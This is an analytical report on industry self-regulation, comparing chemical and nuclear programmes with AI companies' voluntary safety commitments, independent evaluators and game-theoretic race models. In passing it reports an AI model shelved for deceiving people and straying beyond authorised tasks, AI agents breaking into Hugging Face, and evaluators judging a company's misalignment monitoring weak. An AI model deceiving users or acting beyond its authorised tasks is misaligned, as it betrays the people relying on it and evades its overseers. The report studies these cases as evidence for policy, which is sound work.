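The code set requirements for companies' practices rather than their results. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company chose how much to reduce and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress in reports that their chief executives signed. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how rivals may punish one another.

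*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members were about a tenth of the firms but owned a third of the plants.

American plants have to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

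Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Non-members' yearly reduction in toxic releases sped up by about 11 percentage points after the programme started, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox found no sign that membership made firms better. The evidence that it made them worse is weak, because members' slower progress relative to similar firms was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms.

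A careless company had good reason to join, because it could point to the code if accused of negligence and because outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when all had signed. But members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their releases more honestly.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that joined the programme and firms that didn't. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

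The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result for serious accidents, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that the programme prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a fall of 69 percent. But the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it appears only after the model allows for more dangerous firms having joined. Before that adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12.

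If both results are right, the difference probably comes from what each promise cost. A company that prevents explosions saves on insurance and lawsuits, and its workers also want to prevent them. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the company gains little from it if the law doesn't restrict the chemical.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, members had to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. One likely reason is that a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still pollute.

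### How nuclear companies made their promises stick

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. No law required them to, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they recognised that the actions of any one utility affected all the others. US liability law would also require them to share the cost of a major accident, so Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, describes them as each other's insurers.

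The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that visit only. The team watched the staff at work and in simulated emergencies, then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

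Once a year, the institute's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance, because they insured their plants through a company they owned together, which charged less for plants with good grades. A utility that left the institute would probably have lost its cover. The final threat came from the regulator, the NRC. The institute told it about serious problems at a plant, and the NRC could order the plant to shut down.

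Together, these penalties can deter neglect that neither would deter alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility saves 10 a year by neglecting maintenance, and inspectors notice the neglect 80 percent of the time. A bad grade raises the insurance premium by 5 and brings a one in ten chance of a shutdown that costs 100. Neglect then costs 0.8 × (5 + 10) = 12 on average, which is more than it saves. With insurance alone it would cost 4, and with the regulator alone 8, so the utility would still gain from neglect in either case.

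The institute didn't have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a presentation from the think tank CSIS, and the industry responded by strengthening it. Its main test began in December 1984, when inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff sleeping on the job. The institute sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant.

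Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, and rates of radiation accidents fell by a factor of six. The institute's contribution is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and the regulator was also watching the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questions whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

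According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the institute still uses the 1 to 5 scale and requires its members to follow the recommendations in its most important safety reports. It has dealt with members that didn't comply by going to their chief executives and boards, or by calling them before its own board.

### What AI companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Some of the wording was very loose, such as the passage in which the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it didn't apply to the newest model of a company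 slightly behind the leader.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They then looked for public evidence that each company had met each item by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple lowest with 13. Companies met some items much more often than others:

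| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Protecting a model's weights from theft is expensive and invisible to customers, and the average score for that commitment was only 17 percent. This pattern resembles the chemical industry's record, but a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because companies had not promised to publish most of this information and some security measures work better if nobody knows about them. The study also can't show whether companies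 did anything they would not have done anyway.

The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, and their vagueness made later checks difficult. Two researchers scored each item independently, and their scores differed about a quarter of the time.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments included a much more demanding promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the model's or system's risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, as chemical companies had set their own targets, and could change them later.

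OpenAI made its promises depend partly on its rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI was candid about competitive pressure, but if every company had such a clause, a single careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

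Anthropic's promise was firmer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

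On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, without the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

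In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone removes little of the danger, which supports part of this argument. But Anthropic's rivals were already racing when it made the promise. If a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it is no longer in its interest, the promise isn't a commitment in the mechanism design sense, however sincerely the company made it. Anthropic had updated the policy again by May 26.

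### Promises that AI companies kept

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi still credits the old policy with several results. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards that the policy required for more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and laws in California and New York then required such frameworks. A voluntary promise can therefore acquire an enforcer later if it gives legislators something to copy.

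OpenAI has also held back a finished model without a regulator forcing it to. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

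This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety without an enforcer. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few customers want a model that deceives them, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The delay was also short, ending in mid-November when OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies may keep some promises and break others because the promised delays differ in length. Suppose breaking a public promise costs a company $2 billion in lost customers and staff, and winning the race is worth $100 billion. By Gan's figures, a 14-day delay then costs less than $1 billion, so the company keeps its promise. It would break a promise to delay three months, because that costs about $4 billion. By this reasoning, concern for its reputation can hold a company to a short delay but not to an open-ended pause.

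### The White House accord

The US government had no binding system for checking frontier models at the start of 2026, and then added several voluntary ones. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to their models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days.

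The government did not immediately publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not hold companies to its terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on September 9 to release the framework.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

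These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, since anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they might apply, so at first they may have little to measure a company against except its own policies. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company could pass its audits and go on building models as before, much as a chemical company could adopt Responsible Care and go on polluting. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer. In early December neither deadline had passed, so it was too soon to know whether the companies would keep even these promises.

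### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have moved faster on giving outside evaluators access. Amodei promised it in September, and on October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like that of its employees. Altman made a similar promise, and in mid-November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

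Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Nuclear inspectors are another useful comparison:

| | Nuclear institute | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The institute | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they see | The plant, its data and its staff at work | Much of what an employee sees | What falls within a scope agreed with each group |
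| Who learns the results | All the utilities' chief executives, and the regulator if a problem is serious | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions |
| What the company can do to a report | Respond with a plan to fix the problems | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| What a bad result can cost | Higher premiums, a shutdown or executives' jobs | Reputation | Reputation |

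Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

METR's first reports were critical enough to answer some of the doubts about its independence. On October 20, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

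Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by METR on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

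Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's report may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. METR can publish a finding that embarrasses a company, but unlike the nuclear institute, it isn't backed by a regulator that can order a shutdown.

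### Which promises lasted

Companies most often kept promises that required little sacrifice or that also helped their business, such as preventing explosions, describing what a model can do or delaying a faulty product by a few weeks. Specific promises also held better than vague ones. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators was easy to check within weeks, whereas nobody could say what would count as breaking a general commitment to empower safety teams.

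The nuclear institute offers the best evidence that self-policing can work for expensive promises, but it had support from a regulator and an insurer. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) likewise finds that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification of chemical companies provided a check but apparently little pressure, and it did not noticeably reduce pollution.

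AI companies could copy some of the institute's methods without waiting for a law. They could insure one another against accidents, with premiums that depend on evaluators' grades, or share each company's scores with all their chief executives. But nuclear utilities had much less to gain than AI companies do from getting ahead of one another, and they accepted inspections only after an accident had threatened the whole industry.

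These cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. The nuclear institute had expert inspectors, frequent visits, shared insurance and a strong regulator together, so its success can't show whether any one of them would have been enough. The AI promises are also recent, and companies have sometimes changed a promise before anyone could tell whether they would keep it. No company in these cases kept a promise to stop for months while its rivals carried on, unless a regulator had ordered it to stop.

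## Whether seeing rivals' progress makes a race safer

The nuclear institute tells every utility how the others scored, and most plans for slowing AI development also depend on companies learning what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold each other to a promise, this information helps because a firm that sees its rival start to race can respond quickly. Without such a promise, a firm may use the same information to work out how much safety it must give up to win.

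### When any lead wins

Armstrong and colleagues solved their race model under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the model, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same 5 points. It gains nothing, so both teams stay completely safe.

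If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team can take more care and still probably win. The winner's safety averages 67 percent, so the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, and the average risk is 42 percent. Two examples show how publication changes the winner's safety:

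| Capabilities | Winner's safety if each team knows only its own | Winner's safety if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 60% | 100% |

Teams that learn they are close cut almost all their safety precautions, while a team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. In this model, small gaps are more common than large ones, so publishing teams' progress makes the average race more dangerous.

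The result can reverse if the teams are less hostile. The second row below halves both the enmity and the range of capabilities:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses more than 67 percent safety, even at maximum capability, because its rival might be close behind. If capabilities are public, the leader chooses complete safety whenever its lead is at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

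A race is always at least as safe when no team knows anyone's progress, including its own, but nobody can choose that state. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to it, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so a monitor can only decide whether they also learn about each other's.

### When luck matters

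The model assumes that the team with the slightest lead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a race that involves luck. If one side leads by *L*, counting capability minus safety, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

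Suppose two equally capable rivals both choose safety *s*, with an enmity of *e*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by *m*δ/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the cut brings in *m*δ*es*/4. It also costs δ/2, because the rival wins half the time and now does so less safely. The two balance at

*s* = 2/(*me*),

up to a maximum of 1. More luck therefore makes equal rivals safer. The table compares them with rivals whose capabilities are 0.6 apart, using an enmity of 0.8. Both sides know both capabilities:

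| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Winner's average safety, equal rivals | Winner's average safety, rivals 0.6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 | 73% | 25% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 56% | 100% | 93% |

Luck improves safety most when rivals are evenly matched, which is also when publishing their progress makes them reckless. Its effect is mixed when rivals are unequal, because the weaker and less careful side sometimes wins.

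Rivals that know only their own capabilities also become safer as luck matters more, but more slowly. A strong country that can't see how far behind its rival is will keep cutting corners in case the race is close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, publication makes the race safer once *m* falls below 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. So the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies to bitter rivals in a race where a small lead nearly always wins.

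Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less decisive if researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By that standard, a race to build larger versions of known AI models is fairly decisive. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so we can't tell from the model which side of the threshold the companies are on.

The basic model also counts only the winner's mistakes, although a company that comes second may have an accident. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 40 percent less safety at an enmity of 0.8 than in the basic model (unless it would have been completely safe there). Each chooses less because it now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that counting the loser's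 safety makes the race more dangerous whatever the rivals know about capabilities.

### Missiles and satellites

The Cold War missile race illustrates the effect of bad information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate count of Soviet missiles would probably have slowed the Americans down.

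The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, gave the United States accurate news of a close rival. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent before the launch, but he did afterwards. An American launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. The cases also show haste more clearly than they show a loss of safety.

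A country that learns it is far behind may not relax, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate, a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But if the enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the paper.

### How people played the race

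Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people recruited online play a race for money, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and in every round chose either a safe move, which advanced the company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

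The players also earned a little in each round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had taken the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

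A single unsafe move could be very profitable. If both players were safe for nine rounds, they would tie and earn 59 each. If one of them made one unsafe move, that player would win outright. Even at the highest level of risk, the player would have only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so could expect to earn about 99.

People played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the two higher levels and found no significant difference between them. They had also expected willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

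They then looked for other explanations and found that the best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a third higher for each further step behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. When the player's last move had been unsafe and the rival's safe, the estimated odds were slightly lower for each further step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that every move depends on the whole history of the game, so these associations may not show what caused a choice.

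### How language models played it

Later in 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. They compared the first five rounds with the human games:

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

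GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it responded to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move, but a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's.

People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games covered all eleven, Claude Opus 5's covered only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

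When Pham and colleagues changed the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 percent of those that required it to work out the current state of the race. Stronger models may do better, but researchers shouldn't use a language model as a stand-in for a company, or even a person, without checking that it understands the game.

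### What such games can tell us about companies

In the experiment with human players, people tended to make careless moves after a rival did, even when they could lose their winnings. This supports the worry that one reckless company can lower standards at others. Players were also more likely to make a safe move after a rival did, which fits the more hopeful idea behind conditional promises.

But the experiment can't show whether secrecy makes a race safer, because the screen showed every player both players' moves, earnings, progress and risk. The rules also made the race completely decisive, and Armstrong and colleagues' warning is strongest for such races. A useful follow-up would hide the rival's progress from half the pairs, then hide the rival's moves from half the pairs in each group.

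The players also had little at stake. Bonuses were at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. A company's executives answer to investors, staff and regulators, and they have months to think about a decision. This may make them more careful than the players, or the much larger prize may make them more competitive.

### When a contest should hide success

Sponsors of research also have to decide what competitors learn about each other. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a sponsor who wants a particular invention that may be impossible. A firm that hears its rivals have all failed becomes less hopeful and may give up.

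Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 over two rounds. The invention has an even chance of being possible. If it is, each attempt succeeds half the time, and an attempt costs 9. Both firms try in the first round. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a firm whose first one failed. In the public contests, the firm also knows that its rival failed:

| | Sponsor announces successes at once | Sponsor announces nothing until the end |
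|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes the whole prize | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| All who succeed share the prize equally | 7.5 | 10.4 |

Only the last design, which hides results and shares the prize, makes a second attempt worthwhile. In a public contest, firms stop after two failures because the chance that the invention is possible has dropped from 50 to 20 percent. If the sponsor hides results, the rival may have succeeded, in which case the invention is certainly possible and half the prize is still available. Hiding results without sharing the prize gives firms even less reason to continue than a public contest does, because the rival may already have won the whole prize.

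Hiding success and splitting the prize raise the chance of getting the invention from 38 to 47 percent. Halac and colleagues show that this design is best if the invention is valuable enough, but a public contest with a single winner can be better otherwise.

A sponsor could use the hidden design to find a safety method that nobody is sure exists, such as a reliable test for deception. The design would be a poor choice for capability research if the aim is to slow a race, because it keeps firms working when they would otherwise give up.

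### Paying for dead ends

Firms also have a reason to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modeled two firms that can each pursue either of two lines of research. A firm that reaches a dead end keeps quiet because it benefits while its rival wastes time repeating the failed work. Firms may also abandon a risky line too early.

The law does little to help. As Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki explain in *Rewarding Failure*, intellectual property lets firms profit from successful research, but they have no easy way to profit from a failure that would be useful to others.

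A payment could persuade a company to tell a rival about a failed method. Suppose one AI company finds that a training method makes models deceptive. A rival that doesn't know this would waste 10 trying the same method, and the first company would gain 4 from the rival's delay. Any payment between 4 and 10 would leave both better off. If the method could also cause an accident, the public would have a reason to contribute. The buyer would need proof, because a company could mislead its rivals by claiming that a promising method had failed. An auditor could repeat the experiment before releasing the money.

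Telling rivals about a company's methods differs from telling them its score. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that publishing patents spread a substantial amount of knowledge and reduced the overlap between firms' technologies. A monitor that published how a company had improved its model would therefore help its rivals catch up, which could make the race closer and more dangerous.

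### What an AI monitor should publish

None of these studies tested a monitor of AI companies, so any advice for such a monitor is an inference. The results suggest that it should publish companies' safety practices routinely and breaches of agreed limits immediately, but keep the companies' exact relative positions in the race confidential.

Safety practices are the least risky of these to publish. A company that sees its rivals taking care has less reason to fear that it will lose the race by doing the same. In the experiment, people usually followed their rival's example, so news of one company's carelessness could also make others careless. The monitor should therefore publish every company's practices, so that companies see good examples as well as bad ones, and there should be a penalty for carelessness.

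Revealing the companies' relative positions is riskier. If the leading companies are close and have no agreement, showing them an exact ranking of their unreleased models could start the kind of sprint that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If they have agreed on a speed limit, they need to know whether a rival is exceeding it, but not who is ahead. The monitor can measure every company's progress privately and report only whether each is within the limit.

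Monitors have to publish their findings quickly, because Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes secret racing more profitable. Rivals have much less reason to trust the limit if a monitor publishes a finding months later or lets the company redact it.

If a monitor reports only breaches, its silence may just mean that it missed one. Suppose rivals think there is a 20 percent chance that a company is cheating. If the monitor catches half of all cheats and reports nothing, that chance falls only to 11 percent. If it catches nine in ten, the chance falls to 2 percent. The monitor should therefore also publish what it inspected and how often its methods find violations that testers have planted.

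The one case for revealing more about position is when a company is rushing because it wrongly believes a rival is far ahead, as the United States did in the 1950s. The monitor could then say that no such lead exists. It should first check that the worried company is comfortably in front, because if the two are level, they would learn from the correction that they are in a close race.
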